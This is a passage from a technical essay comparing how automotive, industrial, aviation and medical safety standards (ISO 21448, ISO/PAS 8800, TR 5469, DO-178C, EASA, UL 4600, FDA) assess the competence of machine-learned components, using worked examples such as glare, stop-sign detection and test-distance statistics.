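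For high integrity levels, they doubted that more or better training data alone could make errors rare enough. They recommended backups, such as several recognisers with different models and training sets, or a fixed set of safe actions that the learned component may choose from. They also advised against end-to-end systems, in which one network turns raw sensor data directly into steering commands. Such a system has no separate parts for an assessor to check, and any structure that emerges inside it can change each time it is retrained. Tesla, Wayve and others have since built driving systems roughly like this.

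This describes ISO 26262 before it had a companion standard, ISO 21448, which was still in preparation in 2017. ISO 21448 uses ISO 26262's definition of a hazard but replaces the word "malfunctioning" with "hazardous".

### From low sun to a collision

ISO 21448 sets out a chain of cause and effect. Suppose a car is steering and braking itself on a country road while its driver supervises. The sun is low and directly ahead, and a man is crossing the road.

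| Link in the chain | In the example |
|---|---|
| Functional insufficiency | The camera cannot record very bright and very dark areas in one picture, and the training set had few pictures taken into the sun |
| Triggering condition | The low sun ahead, with a man crossing in front of it |
| Output insufficiency | The detector scores the man below its threshold |
| Hazardous behaviour | The car does not brake |
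| Hazardous event | The car approaches a man in its path |
| Harm | The driver does not brake in time, and the car hits him |

A car can have functional insufficiencies in its specification, its performance, or both. A specification, which may be incomplete, is insufficient if it contributes to hazardous behaviour under some triggering condition. ISO gives the example of an uncommon road sign that the car cannot process because the specification omits it. A performance insufficiency is a limit on technical capability, such as the range of a sensor. For example, the specification is insufficient if the car's makers never considered glare, whereas performance is insufficient if they did consider it but the best camera they could fit still produces a washed-out picture.

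The insufficiency is always present in every car of the fleet, but it has no effect at noon because only a triggering condition activates it. The definition of a triggering condition covers conditions that build up gradually as well as sudden ones, so it can include a setting sun.

An "output insufficiency" occurs in one element of the system. Whether it leads to hazardous behaviour of the whole car depends on the design. If only the camera can trigger braking, its shortfall is a single-point insufficiency, because it leads directly to the hazardous behaviour. If a radar can also trigger the brakes, the car fails to brake only when both sensors fall short. Radar is a sensible addition because sunlight hardly affects it. A second camera facing the same way would add little, since the same sunlight could affect both cameras.

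A supervising driver is supposed to correct the car's mistakes. ISO classes falling asleep while supervising as "indirect misuse" because it removes the chance to correct a mistake but doesn't cause one. Manufacturers have to consider such misuse if it is reasonably foreseeable. Many cars therefore monitor the driver with another camera, which has its own insufficiencies and triggering conditions. In ISO's worked example, harm occurs only if a trigger for the car's driving error, a trigger for the monitoring failure, and an inattentive driver coincide.

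Multiplying the three small probabilities could badly underestimate the chance of all three conditions occurring together, because low sun can cause them all at once. The driver puts on sunglasses, which may hide his eyes from the monitoring camera, and he sees the road less well himself.

Misuse can also directly trigger the hazardous behaviour. If a driver turns on a motorway function in a town, for example, the car may not react to a stop sign. ISO calls this "direct misuse". ISO 21448 does not cover deliberate abuse, cyberattacks, or older functions with well-trusted test methods, such as airbags.

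Once engineers know about the low sun, they can change the system by fitting a better camera or using the radar. They can also restrict the function so that it switches off when the sun is too near the centre of the picture. A third option is to hand control back to the driver, but this is a weak remedy here because the driver faces the same sun. Whichever they choose, they update the specification and repeat the analysis, because the remedy may itself create a hazard, for example if the function switches off at every sunset.

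### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448 divides driving scenarios into four areas, according to whether they are hazardous and whether the engineers know of them. A pedestrian crossing in front of a low sun is an unknown hazardous scenario if nobody at the company has thought of it. It becomes a known hazardous scenario when a test driver reports a late reaction at dusk. If a new camera solves the problem and tests confirm it, the scenario becomes known and harmless. Many unknown scenarios are harmless and need no remedy, but engineers cannot tell which ones until they find them. The goal is to shrink both hazardous areas until the remaining risk is acceptable.

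Engineers can test known scenarios directly. They check the sensing, the planning, the steering and brakes, and then the integrated system, and they can reproduce any sun angle on a test track or in simulation. They can't list unknown scenarios in advance, so they have to look for them by exposing the car to a great deal of varied driving, both real and simulated.

Manufacturers first set an acceptance criterion for deciding when the remaining risk is low enough. One of ISO's examples is a rate of one accident per X km, taken from traffic statistics. Another compares an unwanted nudge from a lane-keeping system with a gust of side wind, which drivers are known to handle. Manufacturers then set a validation target, which defines what evidence will count, for example an endurance run of Y hours with no hazardous behaviour.

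ISO 21448 itself uses X and Y as placeholders and leaves the numbers to the manufacturer and the market. It defines unreasonable risk as risk that is unacceptable "according to valid societal moral concepts". So two companies can both follow the standard and release cars with quite different accident rates.

Abbaspour and colleagues list four principles that manufacturers use to justify a criterion:

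- "Globally at least as good" compares the new function with the existing system or a competent human driver.
- A positive risk balance means that the safety benefits outweigh any new risks.
- "As low as reasonably practicable" requires every reduction in risk that is worth its cost.
- Minimal endogenous mortality compares the added risk with the rate of deaths from technological causes, such as transport and machinery but not illness, in the age group where that rate is lowest.

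A system can have a positive risk balance even if its risk is not as low as reasonably practicable. Suppose an automatic brake prevents 100 crashes a year and causes two by stopping for shadows. Its risk balance is positive, but if a cheap change would prevent those two crashes, the risk is not yet as low as reasonably practicable.

With a criterion in place, some simple statistics indicate when an endurance run may stop. If hazardous events occur at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per kilometre, the chance of driving $d$ kilometres without one is $e^{-\lambda d}$. To be 95% confident that the rate is below $\lambda$, the testers need a distance at which a clean run would have had at most a 5% chance:

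$$e^{-\lambda d} \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad d \ge \frac{\ln 20}{\lambda} \approx \frac{3}{\lambda}.$$

Abbaspour and colleagues mention one undesired event per million kilometres as a possible target. Showing that a system meets it would take about 3 million km of test driving with no events, or about 4.7 million km with one. The calculation assumes that the software doesn't change and that the test driving resembles real use. A fleet that drives only between 10 a.m. and 4 p.m., for example, might cover the whole distance but rarely drive in low sun.

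Even a good test programme therefore leaves some unknown hazardous scenarios. The 2022 edition added a clause on the operation phase, under which manufacturers watch for problems once customers are using the function.

### Adapting both standards to learned components

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), covers three sources of danger in a learned component. It is a Publicly Available Specification, which ISO can issue with less agreement among its members than a full standard needs. A flipped memory bit that changes a coefficient is a random hardware error. Data preparation code that swaps an image's red and blue channels is a systematic error. If everything runs as intended and the model still misses a sign in fog, that is an output insufficiency. ISO/PAS 8800 adapts the rules of ISO 26262 for the hardware and systematic errors and extends ISO 21448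 for output insufficiencies.

ISO/PAS 8800 also has a wider scope than ISO 21448, which applies only where safety depends on a system's awareness of its situation. For example, ISO/PAS 8800 covers an engine controller that uses machine learning to improve performance, while ISO 21448 does not.

ISO acknowledges that AI's uses vary too much, and the technology changes too fast, to set detailed requirements for the process or the product. Each project must instead build its own assurance argument, much like a safety case. An annex covers which parts of ISO 26262 fit machine learning, a question raised in 2017.

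In this lifecycle, developers receive safety requirements from the vehicle's hazard analysis, define the component's expected inputs, gather data, train the model and test it. If they find weaknesses at any stage, they return to the requirements or the data. If the component meets its requirements for only some of its inputs, they must report this to the people responsible for the whole vehicle. The cycle continues after release with data from the field, and any retrained model needs a new approval.

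Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, works through an example for BSI, the British standards body. The component finds traffic signs in camera pictures. Safety analysis of the vehicle first sets a permissible number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles. Together with the number of signs that the car will pass, this gives an acceptable chance of missing any one sign. The camera supplies many frames of each sign as the car approaches, and the car must have room to stop comfortably. Hawkins arrives at three requirements:

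- The component detects a stop sign within 80 m in 95% of frames.
- Where there is no stop sign, it is right about that in more than 99% of frames.
- It places each sign within 1.2 m of its true position.

A car at 50 km/h covers 80 m in a little under six seconds. At 20 frames a second, that is about 115 frames, and a 95% requirement allows the component to get about six of them wrong. Six scattered errors hardly matter. But a detector that detects nineteen signs in every frame and misses the twentieth in every frame also scores 95%, and the car will drive straight through a junction. Successive frames of a sign against a low sun look very much alike, so a frozen model tends to make the same error on all of them. The requirement would be safer if it also limited consecutive misses.

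Hawkins combines the three requirements into one, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This common score for detectors reflects how many signs a model finds, how many of its detections are real and how well its boxes fit. Someone still has to justify that 0.90 is enough to satisfy all three original requirements. The model must reach this score across listed levels of rain, fog, ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign, and for sun glare at 0, 30 and 60 degrees.

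The data requirements follow from the same list. The pictures must resemble those from the car's own camera and show signs found on British roads. The boxes people draw around signs must enclose the whole sign, even where a branch hides part of it. The data must include an equal number of samples of each kind of sign and every viable combination of the listed conditions.

The dataset in the example has about 52,000 pictures from Germany, with 43 classes of sign. Its curators remove the signs that don't apply in Britain, but the dataset still lacks British signs that aren't used in Germany. They merge rare wildlife warnings into one class and discard some of the many pictures of speed limit signs. The car's camera will differ from the one that took the pictures, which Hawkins accepts because the two have the same resolution and perform comparably.

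The listed conditions form 1,728 combinations. With 43 classes of sign, that makes more than 74,000 cases, so 52,000 pictures are too few to provide even one for each. Many of the combinations rarely or never occur, which is presumably why the requirement includes the word "viable". In the example, the curators find too few pictures of heavy rain and fill gaps with artificial ones. They use simple formulas to add fog and generative AI to add glare and rain.

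In the low-sun example, a detector that copes with artificial glare has shown only that it can handle the kind of glare the generator produces. Real glare depends on the lens, the windscreen and the dirt on it. ISO 21448 names the windscreen's optical properties as relevant. Real images taken facing the sun would be much better evidence, and they aren't especially hard to collect.

People who took no part in development assemble a separate set of pictures for the final tests, with extra examples of extreme conditions and combinations that human drivers find difficult. Hawkins reports that the chosen model keeps its score of 0.90 up to a haze setting of 0.5. The stated aim was to be no worse in fog than a competent human driver. The haze setting is a number in an image-processing program, so comparing the model with a human driver wouldn't mean much until someone matched the setting to metres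 of visibility or tested people on the same pictures. If fog on the car's roads can be thicker than the 0.5 setting represents, the lifecycle requires the developers to report the limit, and the vehicle's designers might then make the car slow down or prevent it from driving.

The use case is an illustration and skips some requirements of ISO/PAS 8800, but it gives a fair idea of the work needed to meet them. Most of that work is explaining why particular data and a particular score are good enough, and an assessor may reasonably disagree with the explanation.

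### Revisions under way in 2026

ISO has begun to revise all three documents but had replaced none of them by October 2026. A third edition of ISO 26262 is furthest along. The draft of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 6*, which contains the software techniques, has reached the stage at which national bodies comment and vote. According to the ISO project record, a 12-week ballot on Part 8, which covers supporting processes, opened on 14 October, so voting runs into January 2027.

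The new edition of ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* was only a working draft in July 2026. ISO marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision in February, little more than a year after publishing it. In October it registered *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, on definitions and concepts, as the first part of a planned series of full standards. Work began in June on a separate report, which the German standards body DIN lists as *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*.

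### Whether the separation is sound

Using separate standards for malfunctions and insufficiencies creates a risk that a component won't be adequately checked under either. Abbaspour and colleagues at the chip company Qualcomm argue that this happens with components rated QM. They say people assume these components are harmless because ISO 26262 gives them no integrity level, and so don't examine how well they perceive the road.

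One example is a system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways while they continue to supervise. A learned perception component checks whether the car is on a suitable road. On an ordinary road close to a motorway, the component misclassifies the road as the motorway, so the system offers hands-off driving and the driver accepts. The car then computes a wrong path, leaves its lane and hits something.

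Under ISO 26262, the analysis rated the unintended activation S2 for severity, E2 for exposure and C2 for controllability. The digits add up to 6, so the result is QM (quality management), and the analysis notes that the driver is responsible for activating the system only where it is safe. The severity and controllability ratings were the same under ISO 21448. That standard has no exposure rating that could lower the result, and it calls for an assessment of the remaining risk because both ratings are above zero. The same component can therefore need a good deal of safety work under ISO 21448 even when ISO 26262 requires nothing special.

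The rating is also sensitive to small changes, since raising any of the three digits by one turns QM into level A. Abbaspour and colleagues point out that drivers may not know the conditions for safe activation, so one could easily argue that C2 is too optimistic.

The example shows how a hazard could escape notice, but not that one has or how often it would cause a crash. Abbaspour and colleagues assume for the sake of discussion that the remaining risk is too high. The limits they propose for the component also need more work. One allows it to be wrong 1% of the time, and the other allows no more than one error in ten hours. The component must report five times a second, which is 180,000 reports in ten hours, so the first limit would allow 1,800 errors in that time.

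The best reply comes from ISO, which grants in the introduction to ISO 21448 that functional insufficiencies could be called a kind of systematic fault, but keeps them separate because they need different measures. An integrity level sets how carefully engineers must guard against malfunctions, so a QM rating doesn't measure how well a fault-free component detects its surroundings. Abbaspour and colleagues largely agree, since they describe the exemption of QM components as a misunderstanding and rely on ISO 21448 to correct it. Their complaint is about companies that read only one of the two standards.

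Exposure is another reason to keep the analyses separate. A memory chip fails whether or not the sun is low, so it makes sense to multiply the chance of failure by the chance of being in a situation where it matters. With the glare, the situation causes the failure, so how often the car meets a low sun with someone in its path largely determines how often it will fail to brake, and better coding won't change that.

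This is a convincing defence of using different methods, but less so of having different teams apply them. A missed pedestrian looks the same to the driver whether the cause was a bug in the resizing code or a gap in the training data, and engineers often can't tell which it was until they have investigated. Waymo's school-bus failures could count as a fault or an insufficiency, depending on what its specification said. Mislabelled training pictures are just as hard to classify. A team that looks only for faults may find none and close the case without addressing an insufficiency, and a team that looks only for insufficiencies may collect more training data when the problem is a bug.

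ISO allows engineers to write requirements under both standards together, and ISO/PAS 8800 covers the different causes of error in a single lifecycle. It would probably be sensible to keep one list of hazards for the whole vehicle and check each hazard for both kinds of cause, without exempting a component because of its QM label. This would have caught the problem in the hands-off example without a new standard.

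## How general industrial, aviation and medical standards treat it

ISO 26262 is the car industry's version of IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety equipment from the International Electrotechnical Commission. IEC 61508 covers factories, refineries and much else, and assumes that engineers write a specification and then build to it. Aircraft and medical devices have separate rules. In all these fields, committees and regulators have had to work out what to add for components that learn from data.

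### Safety functions in industry

IEC 61508 starts with a machine or plant that could hurt someone. Engineers give the equipment safety functions, each of which brings it to a safe state, or keeps it there, when a particular hazardous event threatens. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) gives an emergency shutdown system as a typical example. Another would be a camera that watches the space under the ram of a factory press and stops the ram when a hand enters.

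Each safety function gets one of four safety integrity levels. For functions in frequent use, level 2 requires fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours, and level 4 requires fewer than one per 100 million. Engineers calculate these rates from the ways hardware breaks. For software, the level determines how rigorous the development must be, much as an ASIL does for a car.

A learned component fits this scheme badly. Suppose the network on the press fails to detect one hand in 10,000, and workers reach under the ram 20 times an hour. The guard will fail about once every 500 hours, which is 2,000 times as often as level 2 allows, even if the hardware never breaks and the code has no bugs.

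*On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) proposes counting such misses directly by giving the learned component a share of the permitted rate of dangerous failures. This requires training labels that are either entirely correct or have an error rate that engineers can calculate well. The errors also need weights, because some matter much more than others. IEC 61508 gives little guidance on this. Its part on software lists AI as a technique for correcting faults and recommends against it from safety integrity level 2 upwards.

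### What TR 5469 adds

In January 2024 ISO and IEC published *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, a technical report usually called TR 5469. It contains guidance but no requirements. India has adopted the text unchanged, and the Bureau of Indian Standards published it under the same title in 2024.

TR 5469 separates the form of a calculation, which it calls the "model", from the numbers set by training, which it calls the "parameters". In a neural network, the model includes the layers and their connections. The model contains little knowledge of the task, much like a software library, so existing rules can usually cover the code that implements it. Most of what the network has learned about its task is in the parameters. The same rules can sometimes cover parameters too. An engineer can check both parameters of a straight line fitted to temperature readings, for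 example, but nobody can check the millions of parameters in a neural network that way.

The report sorts AI technology into three classes by how far known methods can deal with it:

- Class I: engineers can develop and review it under existing safety standards.
- Class II: existing standards are not enough, but engineers can identify extra requirements and methods that make up the difference.
- Class III: no known set of methods is adequate.

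One component can contain elements of several classes. The C++ libraries that run a neural network can be Class I, while the trained network is more likely to be Class II or III. The classes reflect the methods available for checking a technology, not how well it performs, so a Class II network could still be very poor at detecting hands.

A second scale describes what the AI is for. The press examples below are only illustrations.

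| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example on the press |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, where it can make decisions automatically | A network sees a hand and stops the ram |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, without automated decisions | A network checks whether the camera lens is dirty |
| B1 | A development tool, where the resulting function can make decisions automatically | A tool generates the rule for stopping the ram |
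| B2 | A development tool, where the function can't make decisions automatically | A tool suggests tests for the lens check |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | A planning program changes how often people reach under the ram |
| D | Separated from the safety function, with no effect on it | A network counts finished parts |

At level D, existing standards are enough for every class. At the other levels, Class I technology follows existing standards, Class II needs the extra requirements, and Class III has no accepted route. The scheme also allows learning during use only at level D, so a network that stops the ram must finish learning before installation.

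For Class II, TR 5469 ties the test data to the hazards that engineers found in their risk analysis. The data should include enough diverse examples of each reasonable variation of every hazardous situation. The results should also stay the same under changes that a person would consider unimportant. For the press, the data could include gloves, sleeves and tools in poor light as well as bare hands in good light. High overall accuracy is generally not enough, because a network that reaches 99.9% might still miss every hand in a black glove.

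In ordinary safety software, engineers try to design each protective measure so that it doesn't interfere with another. In a learned system, a remedy for one hazard can affect how the system handles another, even if each hazard is tested separately. For example, adding pictures of black gloves to a training set changes the whole network, which may become worse at recognising bare hands. Engineers therefore have to repeat the old tests after every such change.

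TR 5469 also describes ways to make the system less dependent on the network. A conventional back-up can take over when a monitor detects a problem, a supervising function can keep the outputs within safe limits, or several different networks can vote on the output. On the press, a light curtain (a row of light beams that stops the ram when something interrupts a beam) could provide the protection, and the camera would only have to prevent unnecessary stops.

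### A leak forecaster outside the safety function

*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) applies TR 5469 to refuelling ships with compressed hydrogen. Hydrogen can burn once it makes up 4% of the air. The paper's system estimates the size of a leak from early sensor readings and forecasts how the gas will spread, so that operators can act before the concentration reaches that limit. An independent emergency shutdown, run by a conventional logic controller, triggers at 4% regardless of the forecast.

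Flehmig and colleagues classify the forecaster as level D because it is separate from the shutdown. They add an input guard that checks the incoming data, a monitor that looks for unfamiliar inputs and unusual internal behaviour, and a human supervisor who can override the output. A fault in any of these might cause unnecessary action but wouldn't stop the shutdown from working.

The classification is open to question. The forecaster is supposed to help operators avoid an emergency shutdown, which would change how often the plant needs that safety function. TR 5469 gives a change in the demand on a safety system as its example of level C. At level C, a Class II forecaster would need extra evidence and couldn't keep learning in use, although Flehmig and colleagues mention being able to do so as an advantage of level D.

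The plant's last safeguard doesn't depend on the forecaster's competence, which makes this a sensible way to introduce a system with so little evidence behind it. The mean error in the estimated leak rate was 0.052 g/s, but the data came from experiments in an open-ended rectangular channel because no open dataset existed for a ship's tank space. A separate safeguard like this works only where a simple safety function can do the essential job, such as a gas sensor comparing a concentration with a 4% threshold. No comparably simple device can recognise a pedestrian.

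### Ladkin's objection

Ladkin (2024) argues in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* that the split between harmless machinery and learned knowledge fails for adaptive control, in which a controller adjusts itself while it controls a machine.

Ladkin's examples are two NASA projects. In 1989 a DC-10 airliner lost all its aerodynamic controls, and the crew steered towards Sioux City by varying the thrust of the engines. NASA then developed a system for the similar MD-11 that converted pilots' commands from their normal controls into changes of thrust. Ladkin says a neural network made the conversion and continued to learn in flight. In the early 2000s NASA fitted the NF-15B, a modified fighter, with an adaptive controller. The controller was meant to keep the aircraft responding normally after damage to some of its control surfaces, and to improve certain manoeuvres.

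TR 5469, in a passage quoted by Ladkin, divides AI into a "model", which stores knowledge, and an "algorithm", which queries the model to produce an output such as a prediction. Ladkin calls this kind of model an oracle. The algorithm is ordinary software, and existing rules can handle it.

In the fighter, sensor data feed a model of the aircraft and its surroundings, and the model passes information to the controller. The controller does not query the model. It has its own neural network and produces commands to the control surfaces instead of predictions. A wrong command could crash the aircraft, so Ladkin rejects any comparison with a software library that contains nothing specific to the task.

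The argument about predictions is weak, since the quoted passage gives them only as an example of an output. His point about where the learning is located is much stronger. However, his quotation differs from the published text, so he probably worked from a draft. In the published version, the knowledge is in the parameters, and the model is the form of the calculation. That description fits the fighter's controller better, because one controller can contain both the parameters and the model.

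The new wording still doesn't solve the problem of adaptive control, because the controller's parameters change in flight and the scheme allows this only at level D, where the AI has no effect on safety. A conventional function could check the commands and take over if they look dangerous, but an aircraft that has lost half its control surfaces may have no simpler controller to fall back on.

Ladkin would judge learned systems by their accuracy (whether their answers agree with the real world) and their traceability (whether they can produce a chain of reasoning that justifies an answer). He writes that an adaptive controller must be accurate on all inputs within its operating envelope. This is a very strict competence requirement. NASA's engineers tried to verify such controllers by simulating flight under a huge number of randomly chosen conditions, which can find errors but can't show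 that none remain. Ladkin leaves open how to convert accuracy into the risk figures that IEC 61508 uses.

### The successor to TR 5469

ISO and IEC are developing a technical specification, TS 22440, that would turn guidance into requirements. Part 1 contains the requirements, Part 2 guidance and Part 3 worked examples. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* describes Part 1 as a document for use alongside existing safety standards, so it won't replace IEC 61508. Part 1 covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from an AI system, and AI tools for developing safety functions.

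ISO/IEC TS 22440 began as a single document and later split into parts. National bodies had until 11 April 2026 to comment on the committee draft of Part 3, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*. Flehmig and colleagues still described TS 22440 as a committee draft in October 2026. A company that wants to use a neural network in an industrial safety function therefore has advice but no finished requirements.

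### Why aircraft software gets no failure probability

Civil aviation sets the strictest numerical limits on failure of any field discussed here. A failure that could destroy an aircraft must be "extremely improbable", which regulators usually take to mean less than once in a billion flight hours. Engineers calculate such rates for hardware, but for software they follow DO-178C, a 2011 standard from the American body RTCA, which the European organisation EUROCAE publishes as ED-12C.

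DO-178C assigns software a level from A to E according to the worst failure it could contribute to. Level A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, has 71 objectives, level D has 26, and level E has none. The objectives cover plans, requirements, reviews, tests and records. At the higher levels, people other than the developers must check many of them.

A software level does not imply a failure rate, and DO-178C warns against using the level as if it did. Software errors are systematic, and engineers would correct a program if they knew which inputs it got wrong. Failure rates as low as one in a billion hours are also practically impossible to measure. Having 95% confidence in such a rate would take about 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or some 340,000 years, by the same statistics that apply to an endurance run in a car. So DO-178C requires rigorous work, and the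 safety assessment assumes that this work keeps software errors acceptably rare.

This reasoning depends on a specification that engineers can trace to individual lines of code. At level A, for example, tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. If a warning sounds when an aircraft is low and its wheels are up, three tests are enough: low with wheels up, low with wheels down, and high with wheels up.

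A neural network that looks for runways consists mostly of multiplication and addition, with few branching decisions. A handful of pictures may therefore exercise all its code but reveal almost nothing about which runways it can find. Engineers also don't expect to remove all its errors. A network that misses one runway picture in 1,000 may be quite good by machine learning standards, and the safety assessment needs to account for that error rate. DO-178C remains useful for checking that the aircraft's computer runs the network correctly, but it has no objectives for deciding whether the training data were good enough.

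### Learning assurance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) adds a process it calls learning assurance. In its concept paper on machine learning, whose second issue appeared in March 2024, EASA asks for planned and systematic work to find and correct errors in the learning process. This work must give adequate confidence that the learned component meets its requirements at a stated level of performance and copes with new inputs and small disturbances.

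The developer first describes the component's operational design domain and sets requirements for both the component and the data. For a runway detector, the domain would cover approach angles, weather, light and kinds of runway. The developer then shows that the data represent this domain, trains the model, and verifies it on data kept out of training. After converting the model to a form that the aircraft's computer can run, the developer has to check it again, as Valot and colleagues did with their helicopter weight estimator. EASA draws this process as a W, adding strokes for the work on data and training to the older V-shaped diagram of software development.

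EASA asks developers to quantify how much worse a model may perform on new inputs than on the data used to develop it, which DO-178C does not require for software. For large networks, mathematical bounds on this difference are often too loose to be useful, so developers must rely on test results and on the claim that the test data represent real flights. A detector tested only on dry runways could have excellent results and still fail on a wet runway that reflects the sky.

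The concept paper is not binding and does not cover systems that learn in operation. EASA's first regulatory proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, opened for comment in November 2025, with a deadline in February 2026.

Manufacturers and regulators are writing a more detailed process, ARP6983/ED-324, through a joint committee of SAE, an American engineering society, and EUROCAE. It is meant to fit between the existing standards for whole aircraft systems and those for software and hardware. The system's designers would set requirements for a "machine learning constituent", which includes one or more trained models and the conventional parts around them. Specialists would then develop and verify the models, and programmers would implement them under DO-178C. The first version covers models that finish learning before use. The committee was still drafting it in 2025.

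Keeping DO-178C for the implementation preserves a well-tested method for ensuring that code executes correctly. It also creates a boundary where mistakes can go undetected, such as a change in how the code resizes pictures, unless verification after the conversion also covers that code.

### Intent, correctness and innocuity

A group with support from the US Federal Aviation Administration tried in the 2010s to reduce the long lists of objectives to a few properties that any aircraft system should have. Michael Holloway of NASA later explained the result, the three Overarching Properties:

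- Intent: the behaviour that the developers have defined is correct and complete, compared with the behaviour that people want.
- Correctness: under foreseeable operating conditions, the implementation does what the definition requires.
- Innocuity: any part of the implementation that the definition doesn't require has no unacceptable effect.

Correctness here requires more than correct execution. Suppose the definition requires a detector to find 99.9% of runways within 5 km in clear weather, and the trained network finds 99%. The system lacks correctness because it doesn't meet the definition, even if the computer runs the network perfectly. If the definition leaves out wet runways that the aircraft will land on, the system lacks intent. If the developers treat the training set as the definition, gaps in the data also become failures of intent.

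The properties separate a lack of competence caused by a poor definition from one caused by a poor implementation. This helps whoever has to fix the problem, because a better network won't solve it if the developers forgot to include wet runways in the definition. The properties also group coding errors and badly trained networks together under correctness, although the two need quite different remedies.

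Innocuity is hard to apply to a neural network. In hand-written software, an engineer can look for functions that no requirement calls for and show that they are harmless or remove them. In a network, the same coefficients contribute to finding the runway and reacting to the colour of the grass, so there is no separate code to inspect or remove. Developers can test for unwanted behaviour, for example by changing the grass and keeping the runway the same, but they first have to anticipate that the grass might affect the result.

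### A safety case with no pass mark

*The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from the IET, a British engineering institution, concludes that AI developers can't fully show that they have followed conventional good practice, because their methods differ so much from those in safety standards. The IET wants developers to make up for this with other safety arguments. It also warns that following its guidance may not be enough to comply with the law.

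UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products such as driverless cars, consists largely of rules for writing a safety case, the developer's argument that the product is safe. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) explains that evidence and reasoning must support every claim in a safety case. For example, a developer who claims that a car yields to pedestrians at night would have to support that claim with others about the detector, the brakes and the planned response when the detector's output is uncertain, each with its own evidence.

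The standard lists many things to consider, such as unusual road users, poor data and changes in the environment after release. It doesn't specify how many pedestrians the detector may miss, how many kilometres the car must drive or which technology to use. The developer proposes and defends the criteria, and an independent assessor checks whether the safety case covers what it should.

The lack of a pass mark makes sense for a standard that covers many products. A miss rate that would be tolerable for a delivery robot at walking pace could be disastrous for a truck. Developers can also use new kinds of evidence without waiting for a committee to approve them. But, as with ISO 21448, companies can set very different criteria and still conform. An assessor who finds an argument complete has not necessarily shown that the product is safe, and the value of the assessment depends heavily on how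 willing the assessor is to challenge weak evidence.

The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, recommend dividing the operating domain into scenarios, each with its own data and required accuracy. Ordinary training minimises the average error, so it tends to improve results in common situations at the expense of rare ones. If 1% of a car's trips take place in snow, a detector could fail on every snowy trip and still be right on 99% of all trips. A separate accuracy requirement for snow would expose the failure. The National Academies also want a separate team to write its own data requirements and carry out the verification, and they suggest comparing requirements from several independent teams to find omissions.

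They find that current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards, because training discounts rare events and can't guarantee consistent performance in all operating conditions. They want developers to redesign the components to keep a verified level of accuracy throughout the operating domain.

This claim goes too far if applied to every use. A straight line with two parameters that an engineer has checked, or a forecaster whose errors can't disable a shutdown, may meet the relevant standard today. The claim is much more persuasive for perception in the open world, but even there the remedy has a limit, which the National Academies acknowledge in another finding. Engineers can test a detector for unfamiliar objects only on objects that somebody has thought to collect, and they can't check before release whether these represent the unfamiliar objects it will meet. Scenario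 tests can establish competence in snow, but not with a type of vehicle that doesn't exist yet.

### Software checks and clinical performance in medicine

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also separates verification from validation. Validating a medical device means confirming that it consistently meets the needs of its intended use. But TR 5469 notes that in machine learning "validation" usually means a check during training, which does not replace validating the finished product.

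Under the FDA's June 2023 guidance on software submissions, manufacturers describe the design, analyse the risks, report their tests and list known bugs they have not fixed. A January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices adds evidence for the learned component, including where the development and test data came from, how the manufacturer kept them apart, and how well the device performs on patients like those it will serve.

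For a program that marks suspected bleeding on brain scans, software verification would show that it reads files from every supported scanner and draws each mark in the right place. Clinical performance is how many bleeds it finds in real patients and how often it marks healthy tissue. If it finds 90 of 100 bleeds, its estimated detection rate is 90%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be between about 82% and 95%. The draft therefore calls for the uncertainty as well as the result. It also calls for results in relevant groups of patients, since a good average can hide poor performance in children or on one make of scanner.

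A correct mark helps a patient only if someone acts on it. When doctors use a program's output to make decisions, the manufacturer may have to test the doctor and the program together. A test of the program alone would not show whether radiologists ignore correct marks after seeing too many false ones, or trust the program so much that they miss bleeds they would have found without it.

Epic's sepsis model shows why the distinction matters. The Michigan team found the model's weakness by comparing its alerts with which patients actually had sepsis. More thorough checks of the code would probably not have revealed it.

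The FDA sets no single minimum accuracy. It weighs benefits against risks, and for many devices it compares the new product with one already on the market. A modest detection rate could be acceptable in a program that gives a radiologist a second opinion but not in one that decides which patients never see a doctor. Manufacturers can also agree certain future changes with the agency in advance. They must specify what they will change, how they will test it and what results it must achieve. They can then improve a model after release without a new application for each update, as long as the updates stay within the plan.

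### What each regime accepts as proof of competence

None of these regimes gives a general figure for how competent a learned component must be. Under each, someone has to set the figure for the particular use. The regimes differ mainly in what evidence they require and who must be convinced.

| Regime | Evidence of competence | Who sets the required performance |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 with TR 5469 | Test data for every hazard in the risk analysis, or separation from the safety function | The developer, from the risk analysis |
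| DO-178C | Tests against written requirements; nothing specific to training data | The system's designers |
| EASA learning assurance | Representative data, results on independent data and an estimate of performance on new inputs | The applicant, with EASA's agreement |
| Overarching Properties | An argument for intent, correctness and innocuity | The developer, in the defined behaviour |
| UL 4600 | A safety case that an independent assessor has examined | The developer |
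| FDA guidance | Performance on independent patient data, by group and with its uncertainty | The manufacturer proposes it, and the FDA weighs benefits against risks |

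## Calculating how competent a learned component must be

Under the standards, developers decide how often a learned component may be wrong. It makes more sense to derive a tolerable error rate from the harm an error could cause than to pick a round number such as 99%. Pai does this for a neural network that helps pilots taxi safely. The calculation is short and gives definite figures for both the network and its tests, but it relies on an assumption that successive camera images rarely satisfy.

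### From a hazard to a target

Airports use no-entry signs to keep taxiing aircraft out of certain areas, such as a taxiway for traffic in the opposite direction. In Pai's example, a camera on the aircraft films the way ahead and a network searches each image for these signs. When the component confirms a sign, the system warns the pilots. It can also apply the brakes, but the calculation covers only the warning.

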